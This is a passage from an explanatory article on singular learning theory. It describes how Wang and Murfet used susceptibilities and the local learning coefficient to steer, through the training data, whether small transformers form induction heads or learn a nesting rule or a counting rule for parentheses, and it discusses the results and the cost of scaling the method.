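where $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities. One can estimate it without retraining the model, by sampling nearby weights and checking how each property varies together with the loss on each example. To bring about a desired change in $\mu$, one solves the equation in reverse:

$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which selects the smallest change in the data that should work.

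Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit, using the language model from the experiments on stages. Earlier work had linked one pattern in the susceptibilities to the circuit. They retrained the model with the corresponding tokens given zero, one, two or four times their usual weight, with four runs at each weight. Induction heads hardly formed at a weight of zero, and they formed sooner and more strongly at the higher weights. Normal training usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while a weight of four often produced three. The result agrees with the prediction, but because these tokens mostly belong to repeated phrases, anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed that removing the tokens would suppress the heads.

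The second experiment is harder to explain that way. Transformers were trained to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Testing it on those strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks the nesting rejects them.

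When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to look for strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They then generated more strings of those types and trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
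| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | None | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, and further for nesting | 49.7% |

"Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding more of them made all 100 networks learn to count. "Almost equal" strings have one pair too many of either kind and are mostly out of order. Adding more of these made nesting more common, but not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may have failed because they changed the data too much.

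Both rules reject the added strings, so the strings gave the networks no direct evidence about which rule to use. Wang and Murfet still influenced which rule a network learned, which is the kind of control Hoogland wants for safety. The effect of the "almost nested" strings, at least, may have a simpler explanation. They are near misses for the nesting rule, and near misses may make a rule harder to learn regardless of its LLC.

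The original networks also didn't choose between the rules as a Bayesian learner would. Ignoring smaller terms, the posterior odds between two solutions with equal loss are $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in their LLCs. With $n = 10{,}000$ examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of 10,000 to one. Unless the LLCs were almost equal, nearly every network should have learned the same rule. In fact, different runs on the same data learned different rules. The theory helped predict which way the proportions would shift, but it didn't predict the proportions.

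### Larger models

The transformers in these experiments had at most a few million parameters. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU, though later runs with fewer samples took about two hours each on Google's TPU chips. The compute required seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so tracking larger models is feasible but compute-intensive.

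Gordon and colleagues (2026), cited by Wang and Murfet, applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Half of the token clusters they found matched features that another interpretability method had identified in the 70-million-parameter version. This comparison concerns the patterns a model distinguishes and does not test whether LLC plateaus mark stages in the training of larger models.
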